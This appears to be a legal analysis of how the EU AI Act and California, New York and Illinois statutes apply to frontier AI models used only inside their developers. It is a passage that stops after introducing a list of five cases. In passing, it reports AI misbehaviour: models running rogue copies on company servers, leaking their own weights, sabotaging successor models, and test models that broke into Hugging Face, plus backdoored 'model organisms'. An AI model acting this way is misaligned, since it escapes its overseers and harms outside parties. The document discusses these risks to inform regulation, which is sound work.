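# Legal and disclosure duties for AI models used only inside the companies that build them

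## What internal deployment is and which laws may reach it

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build general-purpose AI models, which can write, reason and operate other software. Training a model means running enormous amounts of computation over data to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Staff usually test and adjust a newly trained model for weeks or months before customers get it, and meanwhile they use it for the company's own code and research. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). These periods seem to have shortened since, though companies often do not disclose their exact length. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced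 the model and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic did not plan to offer it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

Researchers call a developer's in-house use of its own AI model internal deployment. Many duties in AI law start when a company offers a model to others, so a given law may apply fully, partly or, for a time, not at all to a model used only in-house. How far it applies depends on how the law defines words such as "deploy", "use" and "market".

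### The definition and its blurred borders

Internal deployment means making a working AI model or system available for use only within the company that developed it. This is close to the definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on governing the practice, and several later papers have adopted that definition. The US statutes say "internal use". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) points out that internal deployment can be temporary or permanent, that it can serve the legal department or the research team, and that the model can help one employee with a small task or run large parts of a project unsupervised.

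Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development. A company is developing a system while it is still building it, and has deployed it once the system performs tasks and produces value for the company, even if nobody outside knows about it. The two stages can overlap because companies save versions of a model during training, and staff can use one of those versions while training continues. Anthropic described staff using Mythos Preview widely "during the later stages of its development", in a passage quoted by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Under Kwon and Casper's definition, that model was in development and deployment at the same time.

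Pre-release testing is meant to find out what a model can do and how it fails, whereas internal deployment uses the model for real work, such as writing code. The two can look much alike, since a realistic test gives the model the same tools and the same kind of task as real work. Testing can also affect systems outside the company. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing in July 2026.

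Early access for partners also blurs the border of internal deployment. Acharya and Delaney, who research in-house risks, still count a system as internal when the company lets in a few outside experts. California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore deploys a model when it lets a bank run it on the bank's own files, but not when it lets a security firm attack it to find its weaknesses. The statute does not define "primary purpose", so it is less clear whether a model is deployed when a partner uses it to secure its own software and also reports back on how well it worked.

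Charnock and colleagues call a model internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure: writing training code, generating training data, running evaluations and doing safety research. They reject the exclusivity test altogether, so a model that the public can also use would count. Models that only the developer can use would be called "unreleased models". Delaney and colleagues take a middle position. Their "internal use" covers unreleased models and in-house versions of released models with greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters.

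Charnock and colleagues' approach is probably better for judging risk, because how closely a company watches the AI that edits its training code matters just as much after launch as before. But exclusivity is the more useful test for working out legal duties, because so many of them depend on whether someone outside the company has received the model. The test does miss models that are on sale and in internal use at once. This is possible under California's SB 53, which refers to the "internal use" of a developer's frontier models without limiting the phrase to unreleased ones.

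### How in-house use differs from customer use

Customers reach a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do, and developers train the customer version to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it. Many of these restrictions don't apply inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe staff working with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful for research. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions and connect it to other models. The system may also have permissions that no customer's system gets, such as reading the company's private code or starting training runs. The rules are looser partly because the company knows its employees and controls the machines. But they coincide with heavy reliance on AI. By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said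 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Outsiders see very little of this internal use. User complaints, independent studies and press reports provide information about a released model, but the public learns about an in-house model mainly what its developer chooses to disclose.

Some researchers think internal deployment could lead to serious harm. Delaney and colleagues trace the risk to two sources, an insider who misuses or steals a model and a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative. Either could sabotage the company's research, help with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon, or give someone else a copy of the model's weights. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) names three scenarios in which the model acts alone. In an "internal rogue deployment" it runs unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, in "self-exfiltration"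 it leaks itself out of the company, and in "successor sabotage" it corrupts the development of later models. Successor sabotage seems the hardest to notice, because the damage might show only in a different model. Stix and colleagues also worry that a company whose internal systems are well ahead of any public ones could gain power that nobody outside can check. These concerns are mostly forecasts. The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

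### Why product-safety law fits badly

Much product regulation ties its duties to the moment a product reaches the market. Cars go through crash tests before sale, and toys are checked for choking hazards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that the main risk of such products is to the consumer, so testing before release catches most of the danger. The approach is also convenient for regulators because it gives them a date, a seller and a finished product to inspect. The EU AI Act's central concepts, "placing on the market" and "putting into service", come from this tradition, and EU law already applied them to machines and medical devices.

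Kwon and Casper list the assumptions that AI rules inherit along with their vocabulary: that development and deployment happen at different times, that the risks come from external use, and that obligations therefore begin at market entry. These assumptions fit in-house models poorly. Staff use an in-house model while they are still changing it. It can harm outsiders without being sold, for instance if someone steals the weights or an agent breaks into another company's computers. The risk may also begin months before the model enters the market, if it ever does. Adler (2025) notes in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that in many industries, a company that uses its own unreleased product cannot harm outsiders. AI companies, by contrast, use unreleased models to write security-critical code.

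Internal deployment also lacks a finished product. An in-house system may call on other AI systems, edit the code they depend on and start training runs that alter later versions. Kwon and Casper doubt that any single checkpoint could capture the combined risk of such an arrangement. Customers push developers towards stable, numbered versions much more than staff do, so an assessment of an in-house system in March may be of little use for judging the system in May.

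METR prefers to compare AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and with builders of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before deployment. METR also counts clinical trials among its examples of testing before release, while Kwon and Casper cite drug law as a field where regulators get information early, because companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Both descriptions are accurate. Drug regulators step in before a drug is sold because trials already expose people to it. On this view, the product-safety idea is less rigid than its critics suggest, and the test for an in-house model is whether people outside the company are already exposed to it.

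A weak model with few permissions can do little harm before release, so a rule that applies only at market entry leaves little risk uncovered. That gap grows as the model becomes more capable and the company gives it more access. METR still calls testing before release likely necessary, because outside users can cause a great deal of harm. It objects only to treating an undeployed model as completely safe.

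### Thresholds and dates

The EU, California, New York and Illinois each have a law that may reach internal deployment. All four laws use the amount of computation in training, counted in arithmetic operations, as a rough measure of how capable a model is. The table draws mainly on a comparison that METR updated on 28 July 2026. The revenue figure for New York comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and the Illinois signing date comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

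| Law | Threshold | Adopted or signed | Dates of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Model trained with more than 10^25 operations | June 2024 | 2 August 2025: duties begin; 2 August 2026: enforcement begins |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
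| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | December 2025; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |

The EU threshold applies to models, while the state thresholds apply to developers. The EU figure is only a presumption, and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can exempt a model above 10^25 operations or include one below it. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so it can have that status before it has a working model. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, which means a model can cross the threshold after its developer has started using it.

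The numbers in California's definitions may change, because the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 1 January 2027 and send the legislature its recommendations.

### A test case

A hypothetical case makes the hard questions easier to see. A San Francisco company with more than $500 million in revenue in 2026 trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 operations. From 1 February 2027, its staff in San Francisco and Dublin use the model, mainly to write code and run experiments for the next one. In variant A, the company releases the model on 1 September 2027, 212 days after internal use begins. In variant B, it never releases the model.

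In both variants, the training run is three times the state threshold and thirty times the EU threshold, and the company meets the revenue test. All four laws will have taken effect by February 2027, so timing matters only for Illinois's framework and audit duties, which begin later. Those duties start four months after the release in variant A, and in variant B the model may still be in daily use when they start.

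The other details matter more. The Dublin office puts some of the use on EU territory, and parts of the EU Act depend on use "in the Union". Work on the next model is a kind of research, and the scope of the Act's research exemptions is uncertain. The 212 days are long enough for at least two of California's default quarterly reporting periods.

Mythos Preview came fairly close to Variant B in spring 2026, when only a small group of partners outside Anthropic had access to it. Delaney and colleagues expect the incentive to restrict access in this way to grow. A model that speeds up AI research would also speed up the research of any competitor who could buy access to it, so its developer has a commercial reason to keep it in-house.

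## When EU law treats an in-house model as placed on the market

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment, so whether it covers a model used only by its developer's staff depends on a few definitions from product law. The most plausible reading is that the Act covers such a frontier model only once staff in the EU start using it. But much of the argument for coverage relies on the Act's preamble, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how much legal weight the preamble has.

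### Systems have two triggers, models have one

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies the law to providers that, in the Union, place an AI system on the market, put an AI system into service, or place a general-purpose model on the market. It does not include putting a general-purpose model into service.

The omission matters because "putting into service" is the phrase that best describes in-house use. An AI system is a model plus the interface, tools and other parts it needs to do work, so a coding agent is a system with a model inside it. If a company built both and its engineers use the agent, the article on its face covers the agent but not the model.

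Article 3 gives the terms their content:

- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) is the first making available of a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market.
- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)) is supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) is supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".

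"Own use in the Union" means that a provider can put a system into service by supplying it to itself. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An in-house tool may have no sales materials, but Pistillo argues that if a provider intends its staff to use the system, staff use is the intended purpose.

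The words "in the Union" are harder to interpret because they could refer to the location of the user, the servers or the company. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general manual on product rules, a product is put into service when it is first used "within the Union by the end user". If that carries over to AI, an engineer in Dublin who runs a system on servers in Oregon uses it in the Union, but an engineer in San Francisco who runs it on servers in Finland probably does not.

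These provisions have not changed since the EU adopted the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed Article 2 only in its paragraphs on high-risk products and personal data, and Article 3 only in its definitions of a safety component and of smaller companies. Legal arguments from 2025 about the Act's scope therefore still concern the current wording.

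### Four routes into scope

Pistillo finds four ways Article 2(1) could apply to in-house use. Some are much stronger than others, and only one applies directly to models.

The strongest premise is own use. A company that builds a system and gives it to its staff in the EU has supplied the system for own use in the Union, wherever the company is based. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish employees from outside users. The weakest premise is the territorial one, because a court might not follow the Blue Guide in looking to where the user is. A smaller difficulty is that the Act's definition of a provider refers to putting a system into service under the provider's "own name or trademark", and an internal tool may have only a code name. A court would probably not accept that as a defence, since the company is plainly acting in its own name when it gives the tool to its staff.

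The market route is broader because it would cover models as well as systems. Article 3(10) covers supply for "use" as well as distribution, including supply free of charge. The Act does not define commercial activity, so Pistillo borrows from two other texts. The Blue Guide describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation on deforestation includes goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". On that basis, a developer makes a model available on the Union market when it gives the model to its own European staff for their work.

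The weakest premise here is that an internal handover takes place on a market. Article 3(10) refers to "use on the Union market" but Article 3(11) refers to "use in the Union", and drafters who choose different words in neighbouring definitions usually mean different things. Pistillo concedes that the broad reading would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The deforestation regulation also counts against the broad reading, because its drafters wrote own use into their definition of commercial activity, which suggests that the phrase would not obviously include it otherwise.

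The Act could also apply through Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers established or located in the Union. A deployer is any body that uses an AI system under its authority for non-personal purposes. An Irish subsidiary whose engineers use the parent company's agent easily meets this definition. A branch office fits less clearly, because the legal person deploying the system is the American company. A recital to the 2026 amendments gives this route some support. In it, the European Union extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision of certain systems to "their deployers within the same undertaking", so legislators evidently thought that one part of a company could deploy what another part had built. The weakest premise is that use alone is enough. In guidelines on prohibited practices, which Pistillo quotes, the Commission describes "use" as happening after a system is placed on the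 market or put into service. If so, the deployer route works only if one of the other routes has already succeeded.

The last route is Article 2(1)(c), which applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo imagines a foreign developer that runs an in-house research system abroad and shares its results with colleagues in Europe, who use them in their work. Recital 12 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as output, and code or an experiment report could well be content. But if every line of AI-written code is output, and Europeans use that output whenever they use a product containing the code, then the Act covers the in-house tools of most software companies in the world. A court would probably want a closer link between the output and its use in Europe, such as a colleague in Dublin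 reading a report and acting on it.

The arguments based on own use, deployers and output show only that the Act covers the AI system. This has limited effect, because most of the Act's requirements for systems apply to high-risk ones, and an agent that helps engineers write code is probably not high-risk. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk fall on providers of models. To apply those duties without relying on a strained reading of "placed on the market", the argument must show that the Act also covers the model inside the system.

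### From the system to the model

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, when a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. Pistillo regards this argument, which has four premises, as the more persuasive of the arguments for covering in-house models.

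First, the model must be general-purpose. Frontier models easily meet this test, but some models that developers use in-house do not. Pistillo's example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the structure of proteins. The definition also excludes certain models used for research before they are placed on the market, though the extent of that exclusion is disputed.

Next, the developer must have built the model into a system. Pistillo argues that serious in-house use nearly always involves this step, because a model cannot do much research without access to code, computing power and tools. For example, Google DeepMind built its Gemini models into a coding agent called AlphaEvolve, and reported that the agent had improved the efficiency of its data centres, its chip design and the training of the Gemini models themselves. A researcher who loads only a model's weights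 to study their internal structure might not be using a system, although the Act defines "AI system" so broadly that even this setup might qualify.

The third premise is that the developer has put the system into service, which for in-house use means own use in the Union. Where the system is used matters more for models than for systems. An in-house system can come under the Act through the deployer or output routes even if no one has put it into service, but the recital applies only to a system that the provider has put into service or made available on the market. If San Francisco staff run an agent and only send its reports to Dublin, the Act may cover the agent through its output without covering the model.

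Finally, a recital must be able to have this effect. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, and are not themselves rules. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice judgment, in case C-215/88, that a recital may help to interpret a rule. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, Pistillo argues against a reading of Recital 109 that would widen a research exemption, citing a line of later judgments that a recital cannot derogate from the articles.

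A developer could use that second line of cases against Recital 97. Article 2(1)(a) names two triggers for systems but only one for models, and the recital in effect adds the missing one, "putting into service". The recital's wording also reads like a legal fiction, since a model that had really been placed on the market would not need to be "considered" so. The counterargument is that the recital only interprets the phrase "making available on the market", which is unclear when a developer is its own customer. Pistillo adds, more speculatively, that legislators may have left models out of the "putting into service" trigger because they thought the recital already covered them.

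The reply seems somewhat stronger, though the question is closer than the memorandum suggests. Article 3(10) includes supply for "use", so the recital does not contradict the definition outright. The recital also refers expressly to systems that a provider has "put into service", a term whose definition includes own use.

Pistillo's further argument, from consequences, is less convincing. It holds that if the Act excluded in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house systems based on weak, narrow models but miss those based on powerful ones. But Article 2(1)(a) does not distinguish systems by the kind of model they contain, so the models can be excluded without excluding the systems. Excluding the models would free them from the duties aimed at systemic risk, which is a serious gap but not an absurd result that would force a court to reject that reading.

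### The exclusion for internal processes

The sentence after the link in Recital 97 appears to limit much of that link's effect. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Both conditions must be met, so an in-house model that sorts job applications does not qualify for the exemption, even if it is not essential to serving customers.

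The exclusion also supports the argument that the law covers some in-house models, since an exception for some internal uses would be odd if internal use never counted. This inference is not conclusive, because the drafters may have written "in any case" only to give reassurance about uses that were already outside the rules. If so, the exclusion implies nothing about the internal uses it doesn't mention.

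The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, list examples of market placement. The law firm Bird & Bird reproduces the list in its commentary, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Most of the examples are ordinary ways of distributing software, such as a programming interface, an app store, a cloud service or a public repository. The last is the use of a model in internal processes that are essential for a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission thus treats internal use that falls outside the recital's exclusion as a form of market placement in itself. As the example is worded, this applies even if the developer has not built the model into a system.

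This entry is poor support for the broad market reading, though Pistillo cites it for that purpose. The quotation in the memorandum stops at "used for internal processes" and omits both conditions. If every internal business use already counted as market placement, those conditions would be unnecessary.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also states that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, which gives them considerable practical force because the Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's analysis, the final guidelines contain no significant explanation of how the duties apply during development, before market placement, although an earlier Commission document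 had promised to clarify this.

### Is building the next model "essential"?

Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) gives two contrasting examples of in-house use. In the first, staff at a financial technology company use an in-house model to produce investment recommendations. Clients never use the model directly, but the firm's service to them depends on it, so Weil treats the company as having placed it on the market. In the second, employees use a model to draft internal reports and summarise their work, and Weil puts this outside the Act. A frontier developer's most important in-house use is work on its next model, and neither the Act nor these examples settle whether such work is essential to a product or service.

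Work on the next model lies somewhere between these examples. The case for calling it essential starts with the fact that these companies sell AI models, and building the next one is their central activity. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code. If a developer could not build its next model anywhere near on schedule without the current one, the current one's role can fairly be called essential.

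One argument against is that the recital concerns processes essential for "providing" a product or service, and a company that is still inventing a product is not yet providing it. The financial firm's clients receive the model's advice today, whereas an AI developer's customers may receive the results of today's experiments in a year, or never if the experiments fail. Another is that payroll, recruitment and legal advice all contribute indirectly to a company's products. If indirect contributions counted as essential, the exclusion would cover almost nothing beyond tasks like summarising meetings.

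One workable test is whether switching off the in-house model would stop or noticeably change what customers receive. Switching off the investment model would immediately disrupt the firm's service to its clients, while switching off a model that runs early experiments would change nothing for current customers. But the same model might also repair the code that serves customers, screen their requests for misuse, or generate training data for a product due next month, and any of these uses would probably be essential. A developer that used a model strictly for early research would therefore have a good argument for the exclusion, but the argument would weaken as the next launch approached and staff found more uses for the model. A company could cross the line without any single decision to do so, and would need records of the model's uses to know that it had.

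### Models with systemic risk

The meaning of "essential" may not matter for the most capable models. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models with systemic risk, in view of their potential harm, "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. This sentence, unchanged since the EU AI Act was adopted, comes directly after the exclusion for internal processes. The natural way to reconcile the exclusion's "in any case not" with "always" is to read "always" as a limit on the exclusion.

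The European Commission read the passage that way in its 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which add a third condition to the exclusion for internal processes: the model must not be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A developer that trained a model using more than 10^25 operations could not rely on the exclusion, even if it used the model only for trivial work, unless it had persuaded the Commission that the model did not pose systemic risk.

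This seems to be the best reading of the recital, but it has two weaknesses. First, the third condition does not appear in the market-placement example that Bird & Bird reproduce from the 2025 guidelines, or in the corresponding answer of the Commission's FAQ. Both mention only essential processes and effects on rights. The shorter formula may be a summary for all general-purpose models, most of which carry no systemic risk, but it could also mean that the Commission has become less sure. Second, the word "relevant" lets a developer argue that a systemic-risk model is always subject to the duties relevant to it, and that no duty is relevant until the model is on the market.

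"Always" should not be read as removing the need for market placement. Otherwise, the Act would apply to a model that a company in San Francisco built, used and deleted without any connection to Europe, and the territorial limits in Article 2(1) would mean nothing. Under the European Commission's 2024 answers, the provider must still have built the model into its own system and made that system available on the market or put it into service. The systemic-risk sentence removes only the defence that comes after those steps.

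### How lawyers have advised on it

Weil answers "Generally, no" when asked whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, subject to the conditions about essential processes and individuals' rights. A table in the firm's guide classes models above 10^25 operations as carrying systemic risk, but the guide doesn't connect this to its discussion of internal use. The omission is harmless for most companies likely to read the guide, because a bank or manufacturer that trains a modest model for its own staff will be far below the threshold. It does make "generally, no" unsafe advice for the few frontier developers.

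In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare, 16 September 2026), Andrš argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The article starts from the break-in at Hugging Face. In its technical report on that incident, OpenAI attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to a research model that it used only internally. Andrš also stresses that AI systems that build their own successors will often do so while deployed internally.

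Weil's and Andrš's general positions are compatible, since Weil allows for exceptions and Andrš claims only that in-house models may be covered. They disagree about what a frontier developer should assume. Andrš's position is stronger here, because the exclusion Weil relies on was probably never available for models with systemic risk. But as OpenAI's research model shows, the result depends heavily on facts that outsiders rarely have. Under the Recital 97 argument, the Act would cover such a model only if OpenAI had put a system containing it into use in the EU, and only if the Act's research exclusions did not apply. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating for models still in testing, so they did not regard the existing text as clearly sufficient.

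### The test case under each reading

The model in the hypothetical case is far above the EU threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. Staff use it from 1 February 2027, mainly for work on the next model. The company releases it on 1 September 2027 in variant A and never releases it in variant B. The table shows when the duties for models would begin, assuming that any release includes European customers, staff use the model through a coding agent or a similar system, and no research exclusion applies.

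| Reading of the Act | Staff in Dublin and San Francisco use the model | Only staff in San Francisco use it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles alone, with "market" in its ordinary sense | A: 1 September 2027; B: never | A: 1 September 2027; B: never |
| Broad reading of "market", which includes business use by the developer | A and B: 1 February 2027 | A: 1 September 2027; B: never |
| Recital 97, with the internal-process exclusion open to all models, if work on the next model is not essential | A: 1 September 2027; B: never | A: 1 September 2027; B: never |
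| The same, if work on the next model is essential | A and B: 1 February 2027 | A: 1 September 2027; B: never |
| Recital 97, with the exclusion closed to models with systemic risk | A and B: 1 February 2027 | A: 1 September 2027; B: never |

With the Dublin staff, the readings give dates 212 days apart in variant A. In variant B, the choice of reading decides whether the duties for models ever apply. The last row is probably correct for this company, so the Act would treat the model as placed on the market from the first day a Dublin engineer used it. If the Dublin office got access only in April, that date would fall in April, because use in San Francisco is not own use in the Union.

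Without the Dublin staff, the readings agree, with one possible exception. The internal-process example in the Commission's guidelines does not explicitly require the process to take place in Europe. If an in-house model in San Francisco were essential to a service that the company sold to European customers, the Commission could argue that those customers connect the model to the Union market. Orrick's observation that the Commission expressly tied every example in the guidelines to that market weighs against that argument, because selling the service in Europe is different from making the in-house model available there.

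A company can also fall outside Variant B more easily than it might expect. Suppose it gives the model only to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and one of them is a bank in Frankfurt that uses the model to secure its own software. The company has then supplied the model to someone else for use in the EU. Even if the bank pays nothing, that is probably a supply in the course of a commercial activity, so the model is on the Union market under the ordinary meaning of Article 3, with no need to rely on the recital.

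Conversely, the company could keep the new model from its Dublin engineers until launch and let them use the previous one. In variant A, the Dublin office would go without the new model for seven months, and the EU's duties for models would be delayed by the same period. In variant B, the company would avoid those duties permanently. The risk to people in Europe would be much the same either way.

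## The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The dates given for the hypothetical company depend on the assumption that no research exclusion covers a model used mainly to help build the next one. The EU AI Act has three research exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that exist only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts developing and testing a product before anyone puts it to use. Article 3(63) excludes some models used in research from the definition of a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments changed none of them.

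Articles 2(6) and 2(8) probably exempt little of what frontier developers do with their in-house models. Article 3(63) may exempt more, because its wording covers commercial development as well as science.

### What each exclusion covers

| Provision | What it excludes | Kind of research | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | A model or system, and its output | Scientific only | When the model or system gets any other purpose |
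| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a model or system, except testing in real-world conditions | Any, including commercial | When the provider places the model or system on the market or puts it into service |
| Article 3(63) | A model, from the definition of a general-purpose model | Research, development or prototyping, including commercial | When the provider places the model on the market |

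Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts a model or system if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which the provider "specifically developed" it and put it into service. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) reads "specifically" and "sole" strictly, so the provider must have built the model for science and must use it for nothing else. On this reading, a general model that the company later hands to a research team fails the first condition, and a research model that staff also use to draft contracts fails the second. The exemption also covers output, so an exempt system in California does not come under the Act when colleagues in Dublin use its results.

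Recital 109 suggests a looser test, which would exempt those who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties for models. A company could then take a model it had built as a product, use it in-house only for research, and claim the exemption. Pistillo's objection that a recital cannot derogate from the articles is stronger here than against Recital 97, because the looser reading would remove a condition that Article 2(6) plainly contains.

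Mixed cases are harder, such as when a company builds an agent purely for scientific experiments on top of its ordinary commercial model. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", Pistillo thinks the agent might be exempt even if the model is not, though another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. Exempting the agent could also affect the model. Recital 97 treats an in-house model as placed on the market once the provider puts a system containing it into service, and a developer could argue that an exempt system doesn't count. This argument would rarely help, because a commercial model usually also runs in some system that isn't exempt.

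Article 2(8) exempts only activities "regarding" a model or system that is not yet in use, so it covers work done on a model but not work that staff do with a finished one. Pistillo, Kwon and Casper all conclude that the exemption ends at any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, it is more a restatement of when the Act begins to apply than an exception to it. Before deployment, it surely covers planning and small experiments, but perhaps not every stage of training. If staff use one saved version while engineers train the next, the exemption has ended for the version in use but arguably continues for the one in training.

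Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both refer to models being "put into service", although the Act defines that phrase only for systems. The wording may be loose, but it fits the view that in-house use can end a model's research phase.

Article 3(63) makes an exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) treats this as somewhat puzzling, since Article 2(8) already excludes research before market placement. But the two provisions differ. "Used for" describes a model that serves as a research tool at least as well as one being tested. On its face, the exception also lasts longer than the exclusion in Article 2(8), because only market placement ends it. While it applies, the developer has none of the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk. Recital 97 narrows the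 exception by requiring research, development and prototyping to be the model's "sole purpose" until then.

The exception makes the market-placement argument circular. The developer could reply that a model used only for research is not a general-purpose model, so Recital 97 does not apply to it. If a court accepted this, only supply to outsiders could end the exception.

The Commission would reply that the exception covers models "before" market placement, and that putting the in-house system into service is the placement. This argument is somewhat better than the developer's, because Recital 97 would do little for in-house models if research use could postpone placement indefinitely. Still, the developer can point out that its argument uses the text of an article, while the Commission's depends on the preamble.

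### Science and product development

Recital 25 says the Act excludes AI models and systems that exist solely for scientific research because the law should respect the freedom of science. The Act also excludes product-oriented research, testing and development, but only until the provider places the resulting model or system on the market or puts it into service. The recital adds that any other AI system stays subject to the Act even if people use it for research, so a company's tool does not qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6) just because its users are researchers.

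The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which separates the two in a similar way and exempts scientific research from some of its obligations. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product and process orientated research as "any scientific development related to product development" or the further development of a substance.

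Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency classes laboratory analysis and in vitro diagnostics, for example, as scientific, and scaling up or improving a production process as product-oriented, whether in a pilot plant or at full scale. It treats conditions as controlled if the company has measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as letting only qualified staff handle the substance.

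Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. The scale test is that scientific AI research happens under controlled conditions and at roughly laboratory scale. The purpose test is that research is product-oriented if it aims to improve AI capabilities, products or the training pipeline. Research into using the company's processors more efficiently would be product-oriented. Simulating how a fruit fly walks and flies, as Google DeepMind did with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, would be scientific.

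Neither test is clear-cut, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, is pure science on a huge scale, and one of the papers announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the original memorandum, accepts that the Commission may decide to count AI research of that size as scientific. Purpose can also be unclear, since an in-house model might devise a new learning method that is general knowledge when it appears and the basis of a commercial model a year later.

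The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports a much wider exemption. Its Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research, including technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research, and mentions no limit on scale. On this reading, a company's work on training models more efficiently could well count as scientific research. The comparison has some appeal because the GDPR also governs digital technology. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) links the GDPR's research exemption to the EU treaties' aim of creating a European research area in which scientific knowledge circulates freely. A narrow exemption in the AI Act might work against that aim.

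REACH is a better analogy than the GDPR for deciding what counts as scientific research under the AI Act. Like REACH, Recital 25 of the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, whereas the GDPR's recital counts applied research and technological development as scientific. If the Act used the GDPR's definition, much product-oriented research would also be scientific, and the more limited exclusion for product-oriented research would cover little that was not already excluded. The GDPR also gives research relief from only some of its rules, whereas Article 2(6) excludes it from the whole Act, which is a good reason to keep the category small.

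The REACH test of scale should not be applied literally to AI models, though. A small quantity of a chemical can reach only so many people, but a small model with an internet connection may affect more people than a huge one on an isolated server. Containment is the part of that test worth keeping. The GDPR is a better guide than REACH to who can do science. Article 2(6) does not limit the exemption to universities, and a company should not lose it just for being a company.

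The Commission's planned guidance may eventually reduce uncertainty about how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply. Stakeholders have asked for more clarity, particularly for pre-clinical research and product development, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Five cases

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave, called a model organism, so that they can study the failure. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, researchers gave models a hidden "backdoor" behaviour and then checked whether safety training removed it. The developer would claim the exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo gives model organisms as an example of what that article covers, as do Kwon and Casper.

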